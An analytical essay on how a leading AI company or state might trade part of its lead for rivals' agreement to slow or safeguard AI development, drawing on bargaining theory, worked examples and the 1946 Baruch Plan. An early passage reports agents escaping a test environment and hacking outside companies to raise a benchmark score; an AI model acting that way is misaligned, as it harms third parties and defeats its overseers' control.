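# Using a lead in AI to win rivals' agreement to restraint

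## What a leader in AI can offer, and what it asks in return

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the world's most capable AI systems, and both governments treat the outcome of this competition as a matter of national power. The leader is the company or state whose AI is ahead. A follower is a developer or state that is behind the leader but could still catch up or do damage. The lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. A leader has things that followers want, such as money, computer chips and the models themselves, so a trade is possible. The leader would give up part of its advantage, and in return the followers would enter a restraint agreement, in which developers or states accept shared limits on how fast, or under what safeguards, they build or deploy AI.

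The limits could be a cap on computing power, safety tests before release, access for inspectors, or a compulsory wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days between completing a new model and using it to build the next one.

### Why developers move before the evidence is in

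An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers intend. Developers are short of alignment evidence, meaning tests and arguments that indicate a system is aligned. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken out of a closed test environment and, without being asked, hacked at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

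Better evidence takes time to gather, and a developer that waits for it can lose ground to rivals. Suppose a developer has finished a model that would sell well, and its safety staff want four more months to study how the model behaves when it has no sign that anyone is watching. The developer alone would lose sales and market position during the delay, while most of the harm from a badly behaved model would fall on other people. If a rival releases something comparable in the second month, the public faces the risk anyway and the delay has achieved very little. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research.

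Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, which is probably a little too strong. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. But a developer that believes its own untested model could do catastrophic harm, including to itself, would rather wait as long as its rivals wait too. It needs assurance that they will, but no further incentive. A developer that thinks the danger is small, or the prize for coming first is very large, does need an incentive to wait. How much a leader has to give away depends on which kind of follower it faces. Public statements are weak evidence of that, because a developer can sign a call for coordination while giving up almost nothing.

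A leader can also slow down alone. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI development (work on the most capable models of the day), without stopping it, so that safety work keeps up. But if the leader stands still and a follower seven months behind keeps its speed, then seven months later the follower has the capability that worried the leader and has made no promise about safeguards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capability would greatly reduce the risk. A typical lead is shorter than that, which is the main reason for a leader to want an agreement.

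Two things complicate this calculation. A follower that learns from the leader's models will also slow down somewhat when the leader does, and it is unclear how much of a lead anyone is willing to give up. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and got no clear answer. The policies she looked at implied "the larger, the better". A state that thinks this way will never give up any of its lead in return for safety.

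### Leading companies and leading states

A leading company and its rivals operate under a government that can bind them all by statute and whose courts enforce contracts between them. That government also limits what they can agree to privately. Agreements between rivals to hold back products can draw scrutiny under competition law, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A leading state and its rivals have no such authority above them. The leading state can offer and threaten more than a company can because it licenses exports, but private firms own most of what gives it the lead, so it has to get those firms to comply before it can promise their restraint to anyone.

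A leading company can therefore slow down while its country does not. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Any ground Anthropic lost was more likely to go to an American competitor than to a Chinese one, so the delay reduced Anthropic's lead but hardly affected that of the United States.

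The company lead is the shorter of the two. In November 2026, Freedom Bunker paraphrased Amodei as saying that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI, a research group, used an index of many benchmarks to estimate that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, in data that run to December 2025. In May, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, had wiped out the American lead. A joint test by UK AISI and CAISI (2026) a few days later, reported in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, found Kimi K3 well short of the best American models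 at hacking. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, while the American models reached step 28.5. Late in the year, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that it could widen to nine. Epoch AI's figure of four months for 2026 measures a different gap, between models that anyone can download and closed ones, regardless of country.

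Estimates of the gap differ partly because they rely on different benchmarks. DeepSeek's model was about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself selected, but eight months behind on CAISI's set, which included tests that nobody outside could have trained for. The gap of only 2.7% that The Next Web (2026) reported in March is the difference between two scores on a public leaderboard, and it does not convert into months. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, models also arrive in jumps, so the estimate depends on which earlier model a new one is compared with. Public release dates also leave out models that companies keep in-house, for which the newsletter ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead. The disagreement itself matters in a negotiation, because a follower that believes the gap is "around 3 percent", the figure that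 the state newspaper China Daily gave in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), will not concede much in return for help in closing it.

### The terms of a bargain

Several terms from bargaining theory recur in every case, and an example of two cafés on the same square can explain them. Each stays open until midnight, mainly because the other does. A café's outside option is what it expects to get without an agreement, which here is the takings from another year of late nights. The larger café would save a good deal in wages if both shut at ten. The smaller one depends on its late drinkers and would rather stay out of the deal, so the larger one offers it a monthly sum. This is a side payment, a transfer from a party that gains more from an agreement to one that would otherwise stay out. The bargaining range is the set of ways to divide the gains that every party prefers to its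 outside option. Here, that means every monthly sum big enough to bring the small café in and small enough to leave the large one better off than before.

Now suppose the small café would spend the money on a bigger terrace. By next summer it could fill the terrace until midnight, so it would do better by opening late again, and no court would enforce a promise between competitors to close early. The large café expects this and pays nothing, so both keep working late even though both would have preferred the deal. This is a commitment problem, in which a mutually beneficial deal fails because a party cannot bind itself to keep it once its power has changed. The same problem can arise if the large café is the one that expects to grow.

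### Inducements and threats

An inducement is anything one party offers to get another to join or comply. The terrace example raises two questions about each inducement: can the leader take it back if the follower breaks its word, and does it make the follower a stronger competitor in the meantime?

| Inducement | Can the leader withdraw it after delivery? | Does it strengthen the follower? |
|---|---|---|
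| Money | No, though later instalments can stop | Yes, where the follower can buy chips or hire staff with it |
| Chips | Shipped chips, no; future shipments and rented computing, yes | Yes, directly |
| Access to models | The access, yes; what the follower has learned, no | Yes, above all in coding |
| Safety techniques | No | Somewhat, since a more reliable model is a better product |
| A share in governance | Only by breaking the agreement | Little, apart from what it learns as a member |
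| The leader's own slowdown | The months still to come, yes; those already given, no | It narrows the gap, less so if the follower lives by copying |

A leader can offer money as a grant or through benefit sharing, which gives others access to the profits, services or technology from advanced AI. Money would matter more to followers than to other leaders. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

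How much leverage chips give a leader depends largely on how the follower gets them. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027, with the largest share coming from chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. A leading state can cut off rented computing. After Washington tightened its rules on such rentals in the autumn of 2026, the Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases (Tom's Hardware). But followers can see that depending on a leader's chips gives the leader leverage. When the United States approved sales of one of Nvidia's better chips to China in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off, to protect its own chip industry.

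A company can close an account in seconds, which makes access to models look easier to control, but closing it does not undo distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that each generation of American models that Chinese developers distil lets them "lock in gains". Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Anthropic's models in three months. American developers now hide their models' reasoning, which protects mathematical proofs fairly well but programming sessions much less because, as ChinaTalk explains, customers can still see the edits a model makes and the tests it runs. They can run the code to check whether the edits worked, then train on them. Coding is also the skill that does most to speed up AI research, so ordinary access gives away the most in the area a leader would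 most want to protect.

Safety techniques are the only item on the list that the leader wants to spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) counts on other companies to adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. But a published technique gives the leader no leverage in a negotiation, because its rivals already have it, and withholding one to bargain with would leave rivals' systems more dangerous during the talks.

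A share in governance means a vote in the body that sets the limits, or a say in how the leader uses its most powerful systems. Unlike money or chips, it addresses rivals' fear that the leader will use a period of common restraint to make its position permanent.

Of the things a leader can offer, slowing its own work uses up the most of its lead. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. Amodei says this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches). Anthropic asked for nothing in exchange. A leader that wants to trade its slowdown for rivals' restraint has to make it conditional on that restraint and be willing to speed up again if they refuse.

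Most of what would tempt a follower to join an agreement would also make it better off outside the agreement, and so more tempted to leave once it has received the goods. This is a reason to prefer inducements that the leader provides over time, such as rented computing or yearly payments, to anything it hands over at the start. Such inducements also give the leader continuing leverage over the follower, which the follower has to accept.

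Threats usually accompany the offers. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", and Anthropic credits those controls with limiting China's supply of the best chips. Threats can also work on third parties. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. A ban weakens the follower while it lasts, and the leader can lift it in a day. But it also pushes the follower to find substitutes, which remain after the ban ends. DeepSeek, for example, is moving its software to chips made by Huawei. A leader can also threaten to race ahead, but if it has told the world how dangerous racing is, it will have trouble convincing anyone that it would do so on purpose.

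### Evidence about systems and evidence about parties

Compliance verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep its terms. It is easy to confuse with alignment evidence, partly because the same people may collect both. Amodei proposes embedding outside experts in each AI company, with the access of an employee, to check that the company honours its commitments and to help assess whether its models are aligned. Inspectors could confirm that every developer waited its 90 days without learning whether any of the models was aligned at the end of that period. Strong alignment evidence for the leader's model also doesn't show whether a follower is training another model in an undeclared data centre.

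Both are scarce. The commentator Zvi observes that companies have let evaluators in but have not given them employee-like access, because they have trade secrets to protect. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original date of the training run that Anthropic says it postponed, so nobody can confirm the postponement. A count of chips or a calendar of training runs could, at least in principle, settle such questions. There is no agreed standard yet for evidence of alignment, which is awkward for an agreement meant to last until the systems are safe. Someone has to judge when the evidence is sufficient, and the party that would gain most from resuming has a motive to accept it early.

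## When to make the offer: bargaining while a lead shrinks or grows

What a leader has to offer for a restraint agreement depends on how far ahead it is when it asks, and on whether both sides expect the lead to grow or shrink. Theory about this kind of bargaining comes from the study of war, because states have often had to negotiate while one was catching up with another. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) reasoned that because war destroys things both sides want, there should always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting, and asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach it.

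### Two reasons why bargaining fails

In Fearon's example, two states have to divide $100. They can also go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and any split that gives each state more than $30 leaves both better off. More generally, if the prize is worth 1 and the first state would win a war with probability p, the bargaining range for its share runs from p minus its own cost of fighting to p plus the other state's cost. Higher costs of war therefore widen the range of settlements that both states prefer to fighting.

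An AI race can be treated like the war, since both are wasteful ways of settling who gets the prize. The analogy is loose in that someone has to start a war, whereas the race is already under way and continues if talks fail.

Fearon found two explanations that hold up. One is private information, combined with a motive to misrepresent it. If each state is sure it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each gains from looking stronger than it is, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Before their war of 1904, Japan understood much better than Russia how the fighting would go. Japan would not have convinced Russia's leaders by saying so, and revealing how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

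AI probably makes this worse because, unlike planes or missiles, it "escapes easy counting" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). A leading company could prove its lead by letting a follower try its best unreleased model, but the follower would learn from the model's answers.

Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, the same one that kept the two cafés open late. When one state is growing stronger, its declining neighbour may prefer to fight while it still can, even if both governments agree about the balance of power and neither wants war for its own sake. In Fearon's account, the neighbour fears the peace it would have to accept once the other side is stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. German leaders before 1914 worried about Russia's growing army in roughly this way. Fearon thinks a Russian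 promise to go easy on Austria in the Balkans would have been too plainly unenforceable to be worth making. He doubts that this fear of Russia caused the war by itself, though it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

### How fast a shift is too fast

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be before bargaining collapses. To stop a declining side from fighting, the rising side must offer it at least as much as it could secure by fighting today. The rising side can hand over everything that is available now. For the future, it can credibly promise only what will be left after it has taken the amount that its new strength allows it to secure, since it would never settle for less. If the present payment and the credible promise together fall short, the declining side fights. In symbols, this happens when

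δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ is what the rising side can secure by force at a given time, and M₂ is what the declining side can secure. B is the value of everything to be divided, now and later. The discount factor δ, a number below 1, measures how much the parties value the next period compared with this one. The left side of the inequality is the size of the shift in power, and the right side is the surplus the parties gain by not fighting.

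If the states are patient and war destroys a fraction d of the prize, the condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of winning. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a sudden jump of more than 25 percentage points rules out a settlement, but a slower rise can still allow one.

Powell also shows that rivals could strike a bargain even over a prize they can't divide. Fearon had allowed that some prizes, such as a throne, might be impossible to divide, and people often talk about AI this way. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Powell answers that the parties could draw lots, with the same odds that war would give them, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser might not accept the result, so indivisibility is a commitment problem too.

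Sometimes the thing being negotiated is itself a source of strength, as strategic territory is. Powell reviews a later model of Fearon's in which a series of small concessions does not lead to war if each shifts the balance of power only slightly. A concession that includes a mountain pass can lead to war because it shifts the balance sharply all at once. Applied to chips, Fearon's model favours delivery in small batches, with special care over the batch that would let the follower train a frontier model.

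### An invented example

Suppose a leader and a follower, which can be two companies or two states, compete for a prize worth 100. If they race, there is a 30% risk of a disaster that leaves both with 0. Under a restraint agreement, the risk is 10%. The winner of a race takes the whole prize, while a deal divides it. (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race also lets developers choose how much safety to give up, but fixed risks are enough to show what timing does.)

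Racing is worth 70 to the two of them together. With an 80% chance of winning, the leader can expect 56 of that and the follower 14. A deal is worth 90, so it adds 20. The follower will refuse anything below 14. The leader will refuse to give away more than 34, because that would leave it with less than 56. The same calculation for other leads gives these figures:

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader expects from racing | Follower expects from racing | Follower's part of the 90 in a deal that suits both | Equal split of the gain: leader / follower |
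|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 to 23.5 | 76.5 / 13.5 |
| 80% | 56 | 14 | 14 to 34 | 66 / 24 |
| 60% | 42 | 28 | 28 to 48 | 52 / 38 |
| 50% | 35 | 35 | 35 to 55 | 45 / 45 |

If the leader's chance falls from 80% to 60%, the least the follower will accept doubles from 14 to 28, while the gain from a deal is still 20. With an equal split of that gain, the follower would get 24 today and 38 later, so a follower that expects the change has a good reason to wait.

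Waiting is risky, though, because the race goes on and disaster could strike before the parties sign anything. That risk would have to exceed 37% for the follower to do better by accepting 24 today, and the whole race carries a risk of only 30%. If the leader offers 34 today, the most it can, a risk of about 11% is enough to make accepting the better choice. The leader can also discourage waiting by threatening to race flat out at once, while its chance of winning is still 80%. Such a race would leave the follower with 14. The threat is credible if the leader expects an equal split later, since it would get 56 by racing now and 52 by waiting.

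Now suppose the two sign today, but the follower can demand new terms once the leader's chance has dropped to 60%. The leader will then get 42 plus whatever it can keep of the 20. Signing is worthwhile for the leader only if it expects to keep at least 14 of the 20. An equal split would leave it with 4 less than it expects from racing today, so it races, and the two together can expect 70 instead of 90.

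This outcome is avoidable. What the follower can expect from racing rises by 14, less than the 20 that racing destroys, so some terms work at both dates. Any deal that gives the follower between 28 and 34 is better than racing for both sides, today and later, so neither could credibly threaten to walk out. A leader that wants an early deal to last therefore has to offer at the start what the follower would insist on later. If the leader's chance were going to fall to 50%, no such deal would exist, because the follower would later insist on 35 and the leader would rather race today than give up more than 34. An early deal can last only if the leader's chance falls by no more than about 29 percentage points, which is also the limit Powell's formula gives when racing destroys 20 out of 90.

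Another option is to slow the shift in power. Fearon observes that a rising state can gain by limiting how much stronger it becomes, if this makes its neighbour less likely to attack. A follower could similarly accept a cap on its computing power as part of the deal.

Freezing AI capabilities without such a cap may gain less time than it seems to. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a leading state whose rival is six months behind. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, so if the leader halts alone, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Gan then supposes that both states pause but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. This makes a secret dash to the frontier faster, so that after two years it takes 5.7 months. From month 18.9, the monitoring needed to deter such a dash costs more than cooperation is worth, and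 the agreement can no longer be sustained. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The inputs are assumptions, so the exact months mean little. But the mechanism is plausible wherever computing power keeps growing during a pause, and it means the parties to an early agreement will have to tighten their monitoring later to sustain it.

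### When the lead grows

A lead can also grow, for instance if the leader's AI speeds up the leader's own research more than anyone else's. Suppose both sides expect the leader's chance to rise from 80% to 95%. The leader then gains by waiting, because an equal split gives it 66 today and 76.5 later. The follower wants to settle at once, but only on terms that will last.

If the leader can reopen the terms at 95%, the follower will get 3.5 plus its share of the 20. It needs 10.5 of the 20 to match the 14 it can expect from racing today. An equal split would leave it with only 13.5, so it may act before the lead grows. A company could skip safety tests to release sooner, or copy the leader's models more aggressively. A state could also turn to sabotage or force.

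These moves would raise the risk of disaster for everyone, so a leader whose position is improving has its own reason not to bargain too hard. At either lead, both sides would do better with terms that give the follower between 14 and 23.5 than by racing. But the follower has to believe that the leader will keep to those terms, and that is harder to believe as the leader grows stronger.

### Reasons to offer early and reasons to wait

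The main argument for an early offer is that the leader can bargain from strength. At 80%, the leader in the example can offer the follower twice the minimum it would accept and still do better than by racing, and it can back the offer with a credible threat. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it alone had the bomb. But a leader may want to wait for evidence of danger, better tools for verifying compliance, or a clearer view of who is ahead.

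Evidence of danger can make a deal much easier to reach. Suppose an incident convinces both sides that racing carries a 50% risk of disaster instead of 30%. Even if the leader's chance of winning has slipped to 60%, the follower will accept a minimum of 20 instead of 28, and the gain from a deal has doubled to 40. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that the more an agreement reduces the chance of catastrophe, the more a state loses by abandoning it.

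*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising companies, with no side payments and no government. Each chooses how fast to develop, and the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits grows as the more advanced one moves ahead of safety research. Of the two strategies the paper compares, only racing is stable when the danger is low, both racing and pacing are stable in a middle range, and only pacing is stable when the danger is high. Under pacing, a company that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader stops at some distance beyond what safety research supports. Because fear of disaster slows the leader first, a leading company that wants its follower to slow down while still behind will probably have to offer it something.

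*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a disaster would hit both sides equally, a side that holds back alone is no safer and also loses the prize, so racing remains rational however frightening the evidence is. Sharing the prize removes the incentive to race. The argument is too pessimistic for cases where one side's restraint does lower the total risk, but it suggests that a warning helps a leader most when the leader has already offered to share the prize.

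The warning may also come too late, or rivals may not believe it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a possible future in which governments shut down a dangerous AI system, delete every copy, and then agree to restrict new training runs. Nobody can count on an incident that is alarming enough to persuade governments and mild enough to leave them in control. The leader is also likely to see the first signs of danger in its own unreleased models, and it has a motive to exaggerate them, since a frightened follower will settle for less. Followers will discount such evidence unless they can check it.

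Tools for verifying compliance are also worth having before a deal. Gan's results depend heavily on what monitoring costs. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues, however, that verification slows a race during development but makes the final stage, when one side could break out, less stable.

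The tools also take time to develop. Chips with built-in limits on their use might need several years, and a state with a lead of seven or eight months can't postpone its offer that long. But it can pay for the work before it has a deal.

Uncertainty about who is ahead can eliminate the bargaining range. If the leader puts its own chance of winning at 80% and the follower puts it at 50%, the follower will insist on 35 and the leader will offer at most 34. The conflicting estimates of the gap between China and the US could have this effect, and tests that both sides trust would help. Uncertainty does less harm when both sides share it, because two sides that both think the odds are even can still strike a deal. Learning more does not always bring agreement closer. Powell points out that as Britain became more certain of what Hitler wanted in the late 1930s, it concluded that it could not accommodate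 him.

A leader could make its offer while its lead is long and agree that the limits will start later, once inspectors can do their work or a model fails an agreed test. This would settle the terms before the follower catches up. But the condition for starting the limits would become the most contested part of the agreement, and a follower that is gaining ground would have a strong reason to argue that the condition had not been met.

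### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

A follower that expects the leader's strength to grow needs some assurance about how the leader will use it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could address the extreme fear that it will use powerful AI to gain lasting dominance and then threaten other countries' survival. They think it is unclear whether such dominance is possible, but a rival that believed it was might attack first. Their "restraint" differs from a restraint agreement in that the leading state may keep building AI but commits not to use it to threaten its adversaries' existence.

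Some of the proposed measures need no new technology. The United States could pledge to respect other states' sovereignty and write this principle into model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants its AI to behave. It could appoint military and political leaders with a record of caution about using force. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, tighten the rules on covert action, and gain more oversight of secret programmes for weapons developed with AI.

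A leading state's promise not to exploit its dominance is hard to trust, because an aggressive government would make the same promise to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable. In Patell and Guest's basic model, a pledge works only if breaking it would hurt the leading state at least as much as exploiting its dominance would benefit it. Public embarrassment is unlikely to do that much harm. Spending money in advance to show goodwill doesn't help either, since an aggressive government would be just as willing to spend it.

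A deposit is more promising in principle. The United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them. In the invented example, a leader whose chance of winning has risen from 80% to 95% gains 10.5 by reopening an equal split, so a deposit worth more than 10.5 would remove that incentive. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and systems that would automatically disable important American assets after an American first strike.

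Patell and Guest acknowledge several limits. A deposit that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer, and a dominant state might simply take its chips back by force. Governments and their intentions change, so a president's sincere promise is little evidence of what the next one will do. Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse harmful requests, and even a system that did so might help to build a successor that did not. Rivals would also need to be convinced that no secret systems existed. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept the most binding measures today, and they are not sure that it should.

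They conclude that these measures would probably not be enough for a rival that was certain the United States would be both dominant and hostile. Real rivals are less certain, so partial reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking. This seems right as far as war is concerned, but survival is only part of what followers bargain over. In the example, the follower survives when its expectation drops from 14 to 3.5, but it loses most of what it hoped to gain. The United States could honour a promise to respect its rivals' sovereignty and still use its position to drive them down to that level. Fearon's declining state goes to war to avoid this kind of peace. To remove that motive, a leading state would also have to commit to a division of AI's benefits that it can't revise once it is stronger.

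## The Baruch Plan: bargaining from a nuclear monopoly

In the summer of 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was the country most likely to build them next. On 14 June the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission offered to give up the monopoly. An international authority would take over all dangerous nuclear work, and once it was running properly the United States would dispose of its bombs. The Soviet Union responded with its own plan five days later, and by the end of the year the two sides were deadlocked. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the episode for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, because influential Americans had seriously considered surrendering their country's monopoly.

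### An international owner for dangerous work

The American offer grew out of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), written for the State Department. A committee led by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, oversaw the work, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, chaired the group that prepared the report. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, taught the others how atomic energy worked and did most of the drafting.

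The consultants did not think inspection alone could work. If countries could run their own uranium plants, an inspector who found one would still have to establish what it was for. Allowing only an international body to run them would make any other plant a violation, whatever its purpose. The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and operate every plant that could produce material for bombs. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to be useless for weapons. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that relying on denatured fuel was impractical.

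The Authority would spread its plants across many countries. If the agreement collapsed, each major power could seize the plants on its own soil, so none would be helpless against a rival that held them all. A seizure would also be hard to hide, which would give the others time to react.

This arrangement would be balanced once complete, but in 1946 the plants were in the United States. In discussing the transition, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted that the American monopoly could not last and that international control would probably end it sooner. The only first step it insisted on was surveying and controlling raw materials. It left negotiators to decide when the United States would hand over its factories and bombs, on the grounds that the timing would affect whether other countries accepted the plan but not whether it worked once in place. The report, which was public and so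 available to Soviet officials, also reassured American readers that if the plan broke down halfway, the United States would be in "a favorable position", since the facilities would still be on its territory.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies and added penalties for violators. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

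Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed, so the Soviet Union could have blocked any action against itself. Baruch wanted to remove this veto for atomic violations. In his speech, reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he estimated that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but only 12 months if it seized one of the Authority's plants. Under the balanced arrangement, every host country could thus build a bomb sooner by seizing a plant, and Baruch thought punishment had to be fast enough to prevent this.

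Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who applauded the speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council's rules. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto had little strategic value. They suggest that Baruch had little room to compromise on it after telling the public how much it mattered. The Soviet government had reason to care about the veto because the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice.

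### Who gives up what first

The resolution that created the Commission already called for progress in stages, each building confidence for the next, but it did not settle what each side would give up at each stage.

Under Baruch's plan, countries would first ratify a charter and set up the Authority, which would survey uranium and thorium deposits worldwide and send inspectors wherever they needed to go. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over everything it knew about producing atomic energy only after the control system was working and the penalties were in force.

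Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse. His treaty would ban atomic weapons at once and require countries to destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. One committee under the Security Council would organise exchanges of scientific information and another would monitor compliance. The Security Council veto would remain, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

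The order of steps in Baruch's plan exposed the Soviet Union. American war planners knew very little about where Soviet nuclear sites were, and an international survey could have revealed them. The danger was plausible, since several American generals favoured destroying the Soviet programme before it produced a bomb. Washington could also have abandoned the process after the survey, keeping its bombs, its factories and what it had learned. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Wallace compared the situation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and the United States asked to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans would be allowed to keep making bombs for most of the transition.

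Gromyko's proposed sequence would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone had checked whether the Soviet Union was building its own, which it was. If the Soviet programme had succeeded in secret, the Soviet Union would have held a nuclear monopoly, at least until the United States found out and rebuilt its weapons. American planners also counted on the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe.

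Trading concessions in small steps would have been hard because the two sides' concessions were not equally reversible. The United States could rebuild a bomb it had dismantled, while a Soviet disclosure, such as the location of a mine, would be permanent. The United States also had only around seven bombs by the end of 1946. The military kept the figure so secret that Truman was shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were. Giving up even a few bombs under inspection might have revealed that the monopoly was much weaker than it looked.

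Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any verification system could have satisfied both the American and Soviet governments. The access needed to assure Washington that there was no secret Soviet programme would have looked to Moscow like a threat to the state's survival.

### The vote, and how long the monopoly lasted

The Soviet position softened a little that autumn, a change the historian David Holloway traces through Stalin's files in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October Skobeltsyn warned that the position was weak because the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all inspection. On 7 November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. But these bodies would have been part of the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway cautions that the files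 do not show that either man thought an agreement possible, or even wanted one. Proposing a reasonable-looking alternative was also a good way to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly.

At the end of December, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report that contained Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, the vote effectively ended the plan, although the following March the Council asked for a second report.

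The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. American estimates had varied enormously.

| Who made the estimate | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science policy | September 1944 | Other countries could catch up within four years |
| Leslie Groves, head of the wartime bomb project | From November 1945 | Usually twenty years |
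| The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants | March 1946 | A profound change within five to twenty years |
| Baruch | June 1946 | Possibly "several years" |

One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Bush and Conant estimated its length most accurately. Truman took his view from Groves, who had the best access to secret information but was the least accurate. Groves believed the United States and its allies could hold back the Soviet programme by buying up nearly all the world's good uranium ore, but he did not share this part of his reasoning because the buying was secret. Bush and Conant thought the Soviet Union could find enough ore, but secrecy rules prevented them from arguing the point openly.

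This mistake made the American alternative to a deal look much better than it was. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal, and decades of dominance, to any deal more generous than their offer. If Washington expected twenty years of monopoly and Moscow expected far fewer, that disagreement may have left no terms both would have accepted.

### Competing explanations

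The best-supported explanation for the Soviet refusal is that Stalin was determined to have a bomb. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Four decades later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up the American one. Stalin may therefore have refused partly because he expected the Americans to keep their bomb. But he also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country and does not seem to have greatly feared the bomb or an arms race, so restraint offered him little.

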